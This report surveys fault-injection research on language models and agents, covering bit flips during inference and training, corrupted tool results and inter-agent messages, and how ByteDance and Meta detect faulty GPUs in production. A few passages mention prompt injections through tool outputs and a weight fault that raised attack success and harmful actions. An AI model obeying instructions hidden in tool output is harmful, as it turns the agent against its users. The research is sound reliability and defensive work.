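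It also tested for changes in how safely agents behave. In scenarios that tempt an agent to do harm, the share of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% for Qwen3.6 but fell slightly for the other two models. Random variation could produce such a mixed result. Rubey and colleagues say the field needs more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

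The researchers tested a single pair of flipped bits in Qwen3.6, chosen because it had made a prompt injection succeed. When they repeated all the AgentDojo tasks with the same damaged weight, such attacks succeeded in 43.0% of cases, up from 31.0%, while the agent did its ordinary work as well as before. On average, random faults barely changed the success rate of attacks. The experiment shows that a fault can make an agent less secure without making it less capable, but it gives little indication of how likely that is.

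### Flips during training

A hardware fault during training can affect the model even after the fault ends, because the model may have learned from the wrong result. In each training step, the forward pass computes the model's predictions and the loss, a measure of how wrong they are. The backward pass then computes the gradients, which determine how far and in which direction to adjust each weight.

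Altenbernd and colleagues trained small language models, based on Meta's LLaMA design, on a single graphics processor. They flipped bits in the inputs to the processor's matrix-multiplication instructions and restored the original bits immediately afterwards, so that the error spread only through the calculation. They then compared each run with a fault-free run that had the same starting weights and data.

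Only flips in the exponent bits measurably affected the final loss, not those in the sign or fraction bits. In the first experiment, which used bfloat16 numbers, flips in the three highest exponent bits produced NaNs, and flips in the next two raised the loss. Apart from NaNs, flips in the forward pass caused at most brief spikes in the loss, whereas flips in the backward pass could cause a lasting increase because they corrupted the gradients. The size of the overall gradient was normally about 2, but some flips raised it to as much as 10^19.

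Training programs usually guard against such spikes with gradient clipping, which scales down every part of the gradient by the same factor when its overall size exceeds a limit. Clipping prevented the worst damage, in which one corrupted gradient could make an internal running average infinite and the affected weights then stopped changing. But clipping also shrinks the correct parts of the gradient. If a flip makes the overall size infinite, the scaling factor becomes zero, so the program discards everything it has learned from that batch of data and adjusts the weights using only the momentum from earlier steps. In a large cluster that combines gradients from thousands of processors, a single bad value could waste a whole step for all of them, though Altenbernd and colleagues did not test this.

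The damage also depended on how often the faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without faults. Flipping one sensitive bit in a matrix operation at every step raised the loss to 7.38. The loss was 4.77 with the same flip at one step in ten, 4.33 at one in a hundred, and 4.30 at one in a thousand, the same as without faults.

Altenbernd and colleagues then tried to repair the damage. Their detector looks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates, especially when the gradient jumps too, and the program repeats any suspicious step. They injected faults about once every 100 steps, in two of the most sensitive operations, and trained each model for 10,000 steps:

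| Final loss | 60 million weights | 350 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| Faults | 3.61 | 3.37 | 3.34 |
| Faults, with suspicious steps repeated | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.26 |

Without repair, the faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. With repair, the loss returned to normal, and the detector slowed training by only about 1%. The experimenters switched the fault off while the program repeated a step, but a defective processor might make the same mistake again.

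This kind of detector worked less well in a harsher test by Xia and colleagues, who injected faults 813 times, about once per step, and flipped four bits in each affected value. When each injection damaged ten values, repeating suspicious steps removed only about 40% of the lasting increase in loss. When each injection damaged 100,000 values, repeating steps kept training from breaking down but still left some damage. Xia and colleagues were comparing the detector with their own method, which did better, and such frequent faults are unlikely in practice. Still, the result suggests that the nearly perfect repair in the table depends on the kind and frequency of the faults.

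The two teams also disagree about faults in the forward pass. Xia and colleagues found that faults in the queries and keys, the values attention uses to calculate how relevant tokens are to one another, barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Part of the disagreement may arise because Xia's team could detect much smaller effects. They repeated identical runs, whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005, while Altenbernd's team looked for effects larger than the variation between runs with different starting weights, which was about 0.006.

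Xia and colleagues protect the backward pass by scaling up the gradients, so that some bit flips that would have enlarged them shrink them instead. Suppose a gradient is 2^−20, about one millionth. In bfloat16, its exponent code is 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the program first multiplies every gradient by 2^15, the code becomes 01111010, and flipping the same bit divides the number by 65,536, which does little harm. The top exponent bit is still 0, so flipping it would still greatly enlarge the gradient. The program divides the gradients by 2^15 before it updates the weights. In tests with ten damaged values at a time, scaling alone removed more than 90% of the lasting increase in loss, but with 100,000 damaged values it was not enough to keep the numbers finite.

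### How realistic is a random flip?

These experiments mostly flip bits independently in randomly chosen numbers. But a graphics processor runs its threads in groups, and a single real fault in a circuit that the group shares can corrupt the results of every thread. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) therefore added two types of fault to an existing injection tool. One replaces the whole group's results with random values, and the other replaces them with zeros. The paper compared the outcomes with tests in a neutron beam. The tool already offered four simpler types, which *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) lists as one flipped bit, two adjacent flipped bits, a random value and all zeros.

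Some hardware defects are permanent, and others come and go with temperature and workload. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulates thousands of permanent and intermittent faults during training. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on machines with real defects. The errors came in bursts and differed greatly between machines. Karamat (2025) points out in *BitFlipScope* that attackers can also flip bits deliberately. Random injection is a poor guide to the harm they can do by choosing which bits to flip.

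If Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues are right that an injected fault need only produce the same errors as a real one, random flips are better evidence for some conclusions than for others. Flipping the top exponent bit is dangerous because of the number format, whatever causes the flip. Average failure rates are less reliable because they depend on every bit being equally likely to flip. A defect that always affected the top exponent bit would do far more damage than the averages suggest, while one confined to the lowest fraction bit would be almost harmless.

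## Experiments that break an agent's tools and messages

An agent can fail even when its model works correctly. A tool may time out, the service that hosts the model may send back half a reply, or a message from another agent may never arrive. To inject such faults without changing the model, researchers can route the agent's data through a small program that alters them.

### Four places to put a fault

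| Place | Example at the parcel depot |
|---|---|
| Result of a tool | The tracking database times out, or returns last week's record |
| Reply from the model service | The text of a letter to a customer stops halfway through |
| Message between agents | The agent that searches the database sends its findings, but the delivery date is missing |
| Memory | The agent reads back an old note with the customer's previous address |

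*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes software that injects faults into messages, tools and model calls. It can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool appear to be missing, or return the error a model service sends when it gets too many requests. It does not inject faults into memory, although corrupted memory came up often in Microsoft's red-team exercises.

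The approach draws heavily on chaos engineering, the practice of breaking a live service on purpose. According to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018), engineers state what they expect the service to withstand, inject a fault into the running system and observe the effect. Netflix's ChaosMonkey, for example, shuts down servers at random to check that the system starts new ones.

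Experiments on agents mostly use test tasks instead of a live service, since a live agent might send a real letter or spend real money. Chaos engineering mainly tests whether a service keeps running, but experiments on agents also have to check the answer, which can be wrong even when the agent finishes without interruption.

### One injection, step by step

Suppose a customer asks the depot's agent when a parcel will arrive. The experimenter first runs the task normally and records every tool result. The tracking tool returns this morning's record, which shows the parcel in the depot, and the agent promises delivery tomorrow. The experimenter then repeats the task, and when the agent makes the same call, the injection program replaces the result with last week's record, which shows that the sender still has the parcel. If the agent now tells the customer that nobody has posted the parcel,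 and nothing else has changed, the old record is the likely cause.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) automates this comparison. The program replays the recorded result of every matching tool call except one, which it changes. When the agent makes a call that wasn't in the original run, the program runs the real tool. A developer can then add a safeguard and test the agent against the same fault.

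The experimenter also has to confirm that the altered result reached the agent. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, no fault took effect in 55 of the 450 runs meant to contain one, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. The average task score fell by 60% over all 450 runs, but by 67% without those 55. The experimenters also sent some runs through the injection program with its faults switched off, and found no significant effect from the program itself.

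Comparing one run with a fault to one run without it is weak evidence of the fault's effect, because an agent may act differently from run to run anyway. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one model call by one second in ChatDev, the simulated software company from the MAST experiments. The runs took 48 seconds longer on average, with a median increase of 14 seconds. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the delay cascading through later steps, but ordinary variation between runs could explain much of it. The pause does not change any text that the agents read, and the gap between mean and median suggests that a few very long runs account for much of the average increase.

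### Tool errors and bad data

Early results suggested that agents cope well with unreliable tools. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checked the outcome, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed booking. Gupta repeated the tasks, reworded them and injected faults into about 15–20% of tool calls, for a total of 1,280 runs. Rewording alone lowered Gemini's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%.

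Gupta also injected one type of fault at a time. The published percentages correspond to 79 successes in 80 runs with timeouts, 78 with incomplete results and 75 with a limit on the number of requests, compared with 77 for a mixture of faults. Gupta concludes that request limits do the most harm, but runs with request limits failed only four more times than runs with timeouts. If the two faults were equally harmful, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

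These faults were also fairly easy to handle. A timeout announces itself, and in this benchmark a second attempt can succeed. Mazumder and Lia tested a wider range, with 12 types of fault and ten scenarios for each. They used five set-ups: Gemini 2.5 Flash in two versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. Adding up their results gives the following:

| Kind of fault | Examples | Scenarios passed |
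|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | Timeout, refused permission, renamed field | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Bad data | Out-of-date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty result | 95 of 200 (47.5%) |
| Attacks | Hidden instruction or false claim in the tool's output | 184 of 200 (92%) |

All five set-ups did worst on bad data, including DeepSeek, the best overall with 105 of 120 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population, and the injector replaced the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The altered result still included the year. Three set-ups presented the census figure as current, and the other two gave the 2024 figure.

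Plausible but wrong data was therefore a bigger problem than outright errors in this test, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Mazumder and Lia wrote all the bad-data scenarios themselves, whereas most of the tool-error scenarios came from an existing benchmark. They advise readers to treat the finding as a hypothesis. Results also varied between runs. Llama passed five of the ten scenarios in which permission was refused in the main comparison, but only three when the researchers reran it as a baseline for testing safeguards.

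The most effective safeguard was a wrapper that retries failed calls. It raised Llama's passes from three out of ten scenarios to all ten, both for timeouts and for permission denials. However, the injector alters only one response, so the retry receives the genuine result, whereas a real permission denial would normally recur. With out-of-date data, Llama passed only three or four scenarios whichever safeguard was used, because there was no error message to trigger a retry.

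Faults in the model's own replies show a similar pattern. AgentChaos (2026), a tool by Gou Tan and colleagues, alters replies in the part of the software that carries web requests to the model service, so it works with many agents without changes to their code. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* lists 65 fault configurations, which the developers tried on five agent systems with four models. In the worst case, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt fell by 50 percentage points, which is a poor guide to the typical loss. Shortened and empty replies did more damage than the most drastic faults because they spread without raising an alarm. Attempts to diagnose a shortened reply succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

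The five systems ranked in the same order of robustness with all four models, which suggests that the design around the model matters. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this question in multi-agent systems. They defined 15 types of fault and injected them by changing an agent's prompt, rewriting its response or redirecting its messages. They concluded that how the agents are connected strongly affects how well a system withstands faults.

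### When messages go missing

The largest of these experiments explains why the layout can matter so much. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, carried out more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks. The tasks came from five domains: an online shop, a shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each task ran in three layouts:

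- sequential, in which a planner instructs a worker, whose findings pass through a verifier to an agent that makes the final decision;
- hierarchical, in which a supervisor instructs the worker, receives the findings, checks them and decides;
- flat, which is the sequential chain plus a direct line from the worker to the deciding agent.

In the main experiment, the researchers either dropped the request to the worker or interfered with the worker's findings on their way to the next agent. They dropped the findings, delayed them past a deadline, removed part of them, altered them or replaced them with an old message. Of the 16,200 faults they scheduled, 15,882 took effect, and 80.2% of the affected runs failed.

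That figure depends heavily on the choice of layouts. Runs succeeded 53.0% of the time in the flat layout, but only 3.3% in the sequential and 3.2% in the hierarchical one. These average to about 20%, which gives the 80% failure rate. At the same success rates, two flat layouts and one sequential layout would have given a failure rate of about 64%. Some runs would also have failed without a fault. When the matching run without a fault had succeeded, the fault caused failure about 97% of the time in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, and between 37% and 62% of the time in the flat one, depending on the model.

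The flat layout did better because the worker had already sent its findings directly to the deciding agent, which therefore had an intact copy when the injector altered the message to the verifier. When the findings were lost on the main route, the flat layout's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the others. When the fault struck earlier, before the worker had produced or received the evidence, the worker had nothing useful to send directly, and the difference was below 0.7 points.

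Repeating a step can serve the same purpose as a second line. On the administration pages, the worker looked up tables in a loop, so it could fetch a lost one again. In 110 matched runs with DeepSeek in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, 82 received another table after the loss and 74 of those succeeded, while the other 28 all failed.

This also explains why changing the model helped so little, since even a more capable model can't use evidence it never receives. In a matched set of 1,408 faulted cases, switching to the flat layout rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of the failures, while switching the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%. The comparison covers only three models, and one of its three layouts had a route around many of the faults. The result supports giving important evidence a second route, but it does not show that layout matters more than the model for other kinds of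 failure.

A layout's name doesn't reliably show how robust it is. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, the hierarchical design was the most resilient, with a loss of 5.5% compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two others. But two of the agents in that design could also talk to each other. The experiments also put mistakes in agents' replies instead of dropping messages, and a second agent can correct a mistake it sees more easily than it can reconstruct a message it never received.

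### Failures without an alarm

Zhou and colleagues had complete records of fault detection for 8,335 failures. Of these, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. The type of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the findings missing | 76.2% |
| Findings altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker lost | 2.3% |
| Findings lost or too late | 0% |

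Software can detect a missing message because an agent is left waiting for it, but when only part of a message is missing, the next agent reads the rest and carries on. In one run on the discussion forum, a message lacked three required pieces of evidence and the verifier accepted it anyway. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the supporting evidence was incomplete. Counting only wrong answers as failures would therefore give a lower failure rate than the published one.

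The direct line in the flat layout barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 16.6% of faulted runs with complete records, compared with 17.6% in the sequential layout. Because the flat layout prevented many of the obvious failures, silent ones made up about half of those that remained.

Different faults also needed different protection. In a smaller test with 106 failures, resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates fixed 67.9%. Checking the evidence and fetching it again when it was incomplete or inconsistent fixed the other 32.1%. Fetching the evidence again worked only while a clean source remained. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted every route, including the one for the new copy, none of the 18 runs in either the sequential or the flat layout succeeded.

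### Could the agent have known?

If an agent repeats an injected false result, it is fair to call the agent gullible only if it had already seen something that contradicted the result. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 1,191 runs with injected faults, which simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The five models tested included DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

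One of their four faults is a false confirmation. An agent asks the booking system to change a flight, and the system reports success but changes nothing. The agent can discover this by looking up the booking again. Every case in the benchmark offers such an opportunity before the agent has to use the false information, but the agent decides whether to take it. The published results for the first run of each case work out as follows:

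| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the confirmation | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| All runs | 141 | 101 |

The agents later relied on the false confirmation in 72% of all runs. Agents that had already seen the contrary evidence still relied on the false confirmation 30% of the time.

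The distinction also changes what the scores mean for individual models. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false confirmation in all 30 of its runs, but it never looked at the booking again, so the test doesn't show how it would have treated a contradiction. GPT-5.6 Luna looked at the booking again in all 29 of its runs and still relied on the confirmation in one. Trusting the confirmation is a different mistake from ignoring a contradiction, because the booking system's instructions state that a success message means it has saved the change. The operator of an airline's agent might still reasonably want it to check every change.

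Small details of the test can change how often agents check. Removing a cue that encouraged agents to reread the booking reduced the number that reread it from 61 to 18 out of 115. The number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

Two of the other faults should have been easier to notice. One changed the date of a return flight so that it contradicted the outbound flight in the same tool result, and all 149 runs relied on the wrong date. The other changed the type of payment but left the payment's identifier as a clue, and 89 of 150 runs relied on the wrong type. Current models can thus miss a contradiction even when they already have the information that reveals it.

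The same test helps to interpret the bad-data results in AgentCheck. The agents that gave India's 2011 population as current could see the year, so the mistake was theirs. An empty result with no error message is harder to judge, because nothing in it contradicts the conclusion that no record exists.

He and colleagues also distinguish avoiding a mistake from correcting it later. In 27 runs, the agent saw the unchanged booking only after relying on the confirmation, and in 26 of these it no longer endorsed the false claim at the end. In 17 other runs, the agent saw the unchanged booking first, yet it still endorsed the false claim at the end of 14 of them. A benchmark that checks only the final message would score the first group much higher, although correcting a statement does not undo what the agent did in the meantime.

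### From chosen faults to real ones

These experiments are good evidence that a particular fault causes a particular kind of failure if they include matched clean runs and enough repetitions. Like all fault injection, they don't measure how often the fault occurs in practice, which requires other evidence.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* comes closest to a realistic mixture of faults. The researchers collected discussions from 1,774 public software projects that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A language model classified 57,240 of these discussions, and the researchers injected faults in proportion to how often people had reported them. Of these faults, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or malformed content and 9.7% were delays or missing responses. In 91.3% of cases, the problem lasted until somebody fixed it.

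With this mixture, the average task score of agents based on two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model didn't keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one. The loss is much greater than in ReliabilityBench. Permanent faults probably explain part of the difference, since retrying a call doesn't help when the tool stays broken, but the two benchmarks also use different tasks and scoring methods.

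The proportions are based on reported problems rather than on every problem that occurred. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* acknowledges that they favour problems that persist and that others can reproduce, a bias familiar from other bug records.

Zhou and colleagues also disturbed the underlying network in 3,600 runs. In 36.0% of them, the agents experienced none of the symptoms the researchers tracked. Corrupting data packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message, presumably because network software checks packets and resends damaged ones. Altered messages are therefore more likely to come from faults in the software that handles messages than from a bad connection. The experiment did not measure how often such software faults occur.

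The missing rates affect practical decisions. In AgentCheck, the five set-ups failed 14% of the timeout scenarios and 50% of those with out-of-date data. At those failure rates, if the depot's tracking database timed out 100 times a month and returned an old record 10 times, the timeouts would cause 14 failures and the old records five. If it returned 100 old records a month, they would cause 50 failures. The depot could count the timeouts in its logs, but to count the old records it would first need a way to recognise them.

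## Hardware faults measured in production training clusters

Companies that train large language models have developed ways to recognise silent data corruption in production. They train each model on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks or months, so even a very rare defect is likely to turn up. A wrong result from one GPU can affect the whole model when the GPUs combine their gradients.

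### Chips that calculate wrongly

In production, the cause of a fault is often a physical defect in one particular chip, whereas experiments such as those by Altenbernd and colleagues simulate faults that could occur in any chip. A transistor may be malformed, a signal may arrive slightly late, or a circuit may wear out with use. The chip then repeatedly gets certain calculations wrong and does the rest correctly.

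Error-correcting memory doesn't catch a processor's calculation errors, because its extra bits protect a number only after the processor has calculated it. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a processor that calculates 2 × 3 as 5. The memory would store extra bits that match the 5, so its check would pass.

Dixit and colleagues traced missing files in a database at Facebook, now Meta, to one core (calculating unit) of one processor. The core returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, although it calculated 1.1^52 correctly. The decompression software used power calculations like these to work out file sizes and skipped any file with a size of zero. The machine's logs contained no sign of a problem.

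Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors, or very roughly one per thousand machines. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar rate at Google, with a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. Both reports concerned general-purpose processors, not GPUs. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reported that, for every type of computing chip in data centres, manufacturing tests miss at least ten times as many defective chips as the industry's targets allow.

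### Visible and hidden failures

Silent data corruption accounted for only a small share of the known interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training on 16,384 GPUs, which Meta described in a 2024 paper. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's rate of about one failure every 2.78 hours, which would be some 466 in total. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six interruptions, or a little over 1%, to silent data corruption. That count excludes corruption that nobody noticed.

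Wan and colleagues give a broader picture from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Over three months, they recorded the following incidents in 778,135 training jobs:

| Category | Incidents | Share | Main symptom or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit failure | 39,687 | 71.7% | An error in CUDA, the software that runs programs on GPUs |
| Implicit failure | 6,096 | 11.0% | The job hangs without an error message |
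| Manual restart | 9,582 | 17.3% | Engineers change the code or data |

An implicit failure is one whose source is hard to identify, and most of these failures were not silent in the usual sense. The job hung in 5,506 cases and slowed down in 442. Only 148 cases involved NaN values, which silent corruption can cause. The same symptom can also have different causes. Wan and colleagues studied one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs and traced 21 illegal memory accesses to the infrastructure and 41 to users' code.

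ByteDance's ByteRobust system tries the quickest remedies first. It checks the network, GPUs and operating systems every few seconds and removes a machine immediately if the evidence clearly points to it. Otherwise it stops the job and runs diagnostic tests. If these find nothing, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary, and if the job fails again, it undoes recent code changes. In 19 large jobs, removing machines after the continuous checks resolved 32.5% of failures, restarting resolved 22.7%, and undoing code changes resolved 9.2%.

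Only 1.2% of failures required the last resort, in which groups of machines replay a smaller version of the job. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is defective. ByteRobust first divides them into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the fault appears in the group 12–15. It then regroups them by their remainder after division by six, and the fault appears in the group 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 belongs to both groups. Two rounds are enough to find a single defective machine if its fault appears both times, but an intermittent fault might not.

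When a job hangs, ByteRobust compares what the processes on each machine are doing and removes the whole group of machines running the unusual processes. A group might have eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept the removal of healthy machines because thousands of GPUs would sit idle during a more precise search. ByteRobust therefore does not narrow the fault down beyond the group, at least until the job is running again. With this approach, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. NaN values still took 71 minutes to resolve on average, compared with 93 seconds for a CUDA error.

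Some machines calculate correctly but too slowly, and ordinary health checks often miss them. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that monitors speed during training and tests machines before they join a job. The system cut run-to-run variation in step time from 20% to 1%.

### Replaying the run that failed

ByteDance staff and university researchers presented two studies of silent data corruption at OSDI, a computer systems conference, in July 2026. In one of them, *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 GPUs with confirmed defects. Tests before deployment had caught a quarter of the defects. Another quarter appeared in the first two months of use, 10% within six months and the remaining 40% after about a year.

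Zheng and colleagues attribute the late cases to ageing. According to the vendor's analysis, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of a GPU's circuits, and the error rate usually rises once errors begin. Ageing is a plausible cause, but the dates show only when somebody first detected an error, so some older defects may have stayed hidden until a new job supplied the data that triggered them.

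The errors depend strongly on the type of calculation and the numbers involved. The researchers tested four of the GPUs on matrix multiplication in six number formats. All four gave correct results in both 16-bit formats, but three made errors with 32-bit numbers and three with 64-bit numbers. In a separate test, one GPU made errors with 32-bit numbers only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and its average error was below 0.001. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts showed no sign of the faults.

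Standard stress tests repeat a limited set of calculations, so they miss many defective GPUs. The hardware vendor's tools detected 30% of the confirmed defective GPUs, and a stress test called GPU-Burn detected 20%. Even PEPPA-X, a method that searches for inputs likely to expose faults, detected only 37.5%.

Engineers also tend to suspect the software first. In one case, a GPU miscounted the tokens it had to process, and the program later crashed at a correct line of code. In another, engineers ran the same training job ten times from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The loss jumped in at least six of the runs, but not always at the same step. A software bug would normally cause the jump at the same step each time, so the varying timing suggested a hardware fault.

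Zheng and colleagues built a system, SDCHunter, that replays the exact model and data involved in the failure. This requires healthy GPUs to give identical results every time. Normally they don't, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of additions can vary with network conditions. ByteDance therefore fixes this order, along with the random choices made during training. The change affected the duration of a training step by less than 0.01%. Diagnosis then proceeds as follows:

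1. After a crash or a suspicious change in the loss, SDCHunter reloads a recent checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves, each with complete copies of the model.
2. Both halves process the same data, and SDCHunter compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. If they disagree, a further copy on spare machines can settle which half is wrong.
3. The system removes the affected group of machines, and training resumes on the others.
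4. The suspect group and a healthy group repeat the calculation separately while SDCHunter compares all the intermediate results. The earliest mismatch identifies the suspect GPU.
5. That GPU repeats the calculation until the error recurs and confirms the defect.

Comparing only the numbers between stages adds less than 4% to running time, whereas fingerprinting every intermediate result can make training several times slower. Zheng and colleagues report that jobs resume within an hour and that identifying the defective GPU takes under an hour more, instead of several days. SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs in production.

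It detected 100% of the confirmed defective GPUs, but that figure excludes any defective GPUs that no method has exposed. In a test with artificial faults, it detected 91%. The defects recurred at rates ranging from every replay to one in 100 million. A replay of fewer than 100 training steps seems unlikely to expose the rarest ones, unless the one-in-100-million figure refers to individual calculations, since each step contains a great many.

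Closer monitoring doesn't always make hardware faults easier to find. Two defective GPUs made fewer errors when researchers recorded more of their intermediate results, probably because the recording changed the timing of the calculations.

### Checking the arithmetic during training

SDCHunter needs a suspicious symptom before it starts. AEGIS, which Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, presented at the same conference, checks calculations while training continues. One of its checks uses a property of matrix multiplication:

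(A × B) × 1 = A × (B × 1)

Here 1 is a column of ones, so multiplying by it adds up each row. Suppose A has the single row (1, 2) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product is (19, 22), which adds up to 41. Adding up the rows of B first gives 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is also 41. If a defective GPU returned 23 instead of 22, the first total would be 42 and the two would not match. The check takes little compute because the second calculation avoids the full multiplication.

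Rounding complicates this because bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so the two totals can differ even on a healthy GPU. Ma and colleagues had tried a similar check and found it unreliable. AEGIS adds up the results before the final rounding, while the GPU still holds them as 32-bit numbers. In tests with artificial errors, this allowed it to detect errors about 10,000 times smaller.

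A large difference between the totals only suggests an error, so AEGIS saves the numbers it needs to repeat the calculation later, usually while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs. It confirms an error only if the original and repeated results differ.

AEGIS also checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The two versions should match to the last bit, so AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of each and compares them. This check found 12 of the 18 incidents that AEGIS identified over 35 million GPU-hours, while the arithmetic checks and related warnings found the other six.

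The 18 incidents involved 13 defective GPUs. Three incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss, and the other 15 were silent. Each fault recurred on the GPU where it first appeared, seconds to days later. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later. In another case, one bit of a stored number flipped and the error-correcting memory didn't report it, so memory isn't always as well protected as its design suggests.

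AEGIS slowed training by 0.86% in production. Running all the checks every time slowed it by about 2.4% on average in tests with up to 1,024 GPUs, so ByteDance applied the arithmetic checks to only a sample of calculations. Some errors may therefore have gone unnoticed. Other tests and analyses of failed jobs found one more defective GPU, which had made an error in a part of the model that AEGIS doesn't check.

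Lei and colleagues also tested eight machines with known defects. AEGIS detected all eight within ten training runs each, while the vendor's tests detected two. The comparison puts the vendor's tests at a disadvantage, because all eight machines had passed offline tests before entering service. Wan and colleagues put the vendor tests' detection rate at 70%, while the rate was 30% in Zheng's study and 25% in Lei's. The rate depends heavily on which defects earlier tests have already removed.

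False alarms are harder to count because AEGIS also issues warnings about unusual differences that it hasn't confirmed as errors. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults and six from a single suspicious GPU that offline tools could not diagnose. Three others came early in training, when unusual numbers are common, and may have been harmless. Even a real mismatch doesn't prove that the hardware is defective, since one came from a software bug that overwrote memory.

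### The same loss with different weights

Ma and colleagues studied what happens when a defective machine stays in use. A cloud provider lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using the same data and order of calculations. Healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

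To measure the errors in a single training step, the researchers copied the healthy machine's weights to the defective one after each step, so that errors could not build up. Even on the worst machine, the difference between the two gradients never exceeded 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. When they then let the errors accumulate, the weights gradually drifted apart, but the loss remained nearly identical on all 15 machines.

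On one machine, the weights matched those of its healthy partner until step 450 and then diverged quickly. On most machines, the weights drifted at similar rates, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly trigger the drift. Once the weights differ slightly, further training moves them towards different solutions, and many different sets of weights can predict text equally well.

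This also explains why most fine-tuned models performed normally. The researchers further trained Mistral-7B, an existing language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, which tests reading comprehension, the healthy machine's model answered 90.8% correctly. Engineers choose the order of the training data arbitrarily in every run, and when the researchers reshuffled it on a healthy machine, 6.7% of the answers changed and accuracy was 89.5%. Most of the defective machines changed no more answers than this reshuffling did.

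Training on CosmosQA produced one severe exception. The loss jumped on three machines. Two of the models recovered, but on the third machine the jump came near the end of training, and the final model answered every question incorrectly. The same machine produced normal models on the other two tasks scored in the main results, so whether a defect ruins a model can depend on the training job.

A smooth loss curve is poor evidence that the hardware is working correctly. Zheng and colleagues found that monitoring the loss and gradient size detected only 25% of their confirmed defective GPUs. A sudden jump is a useful warning, but bad data or a software bug can also cause one, and the corruption may have started some time earlier. Operators who rely on the loss may therefore restart from a checkpoint that already contains errors.

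Ma's experiments don't show that silent corruption is usually harmless in large runs. Each model was small enough to train on one machine, and none of the pre-training runs had a jump in loss, although such jumps occur in practice. The machines had also failed the provider's tests, so the sample excludes defects that such tests miss. However, each defective machine did all the calculations for its model, which should have made the effects easier to see than in a cluster where most machines are healthy.

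### How often does it happen?

Dividing the published counts by the amount of computing gives a rough rate:

| Training | GPU-hours | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 21 million | 6 that interrupted training | 3.5 million |
| ByteDance, AEGIS | 35 million | 18 confirmed | 1.9 million |

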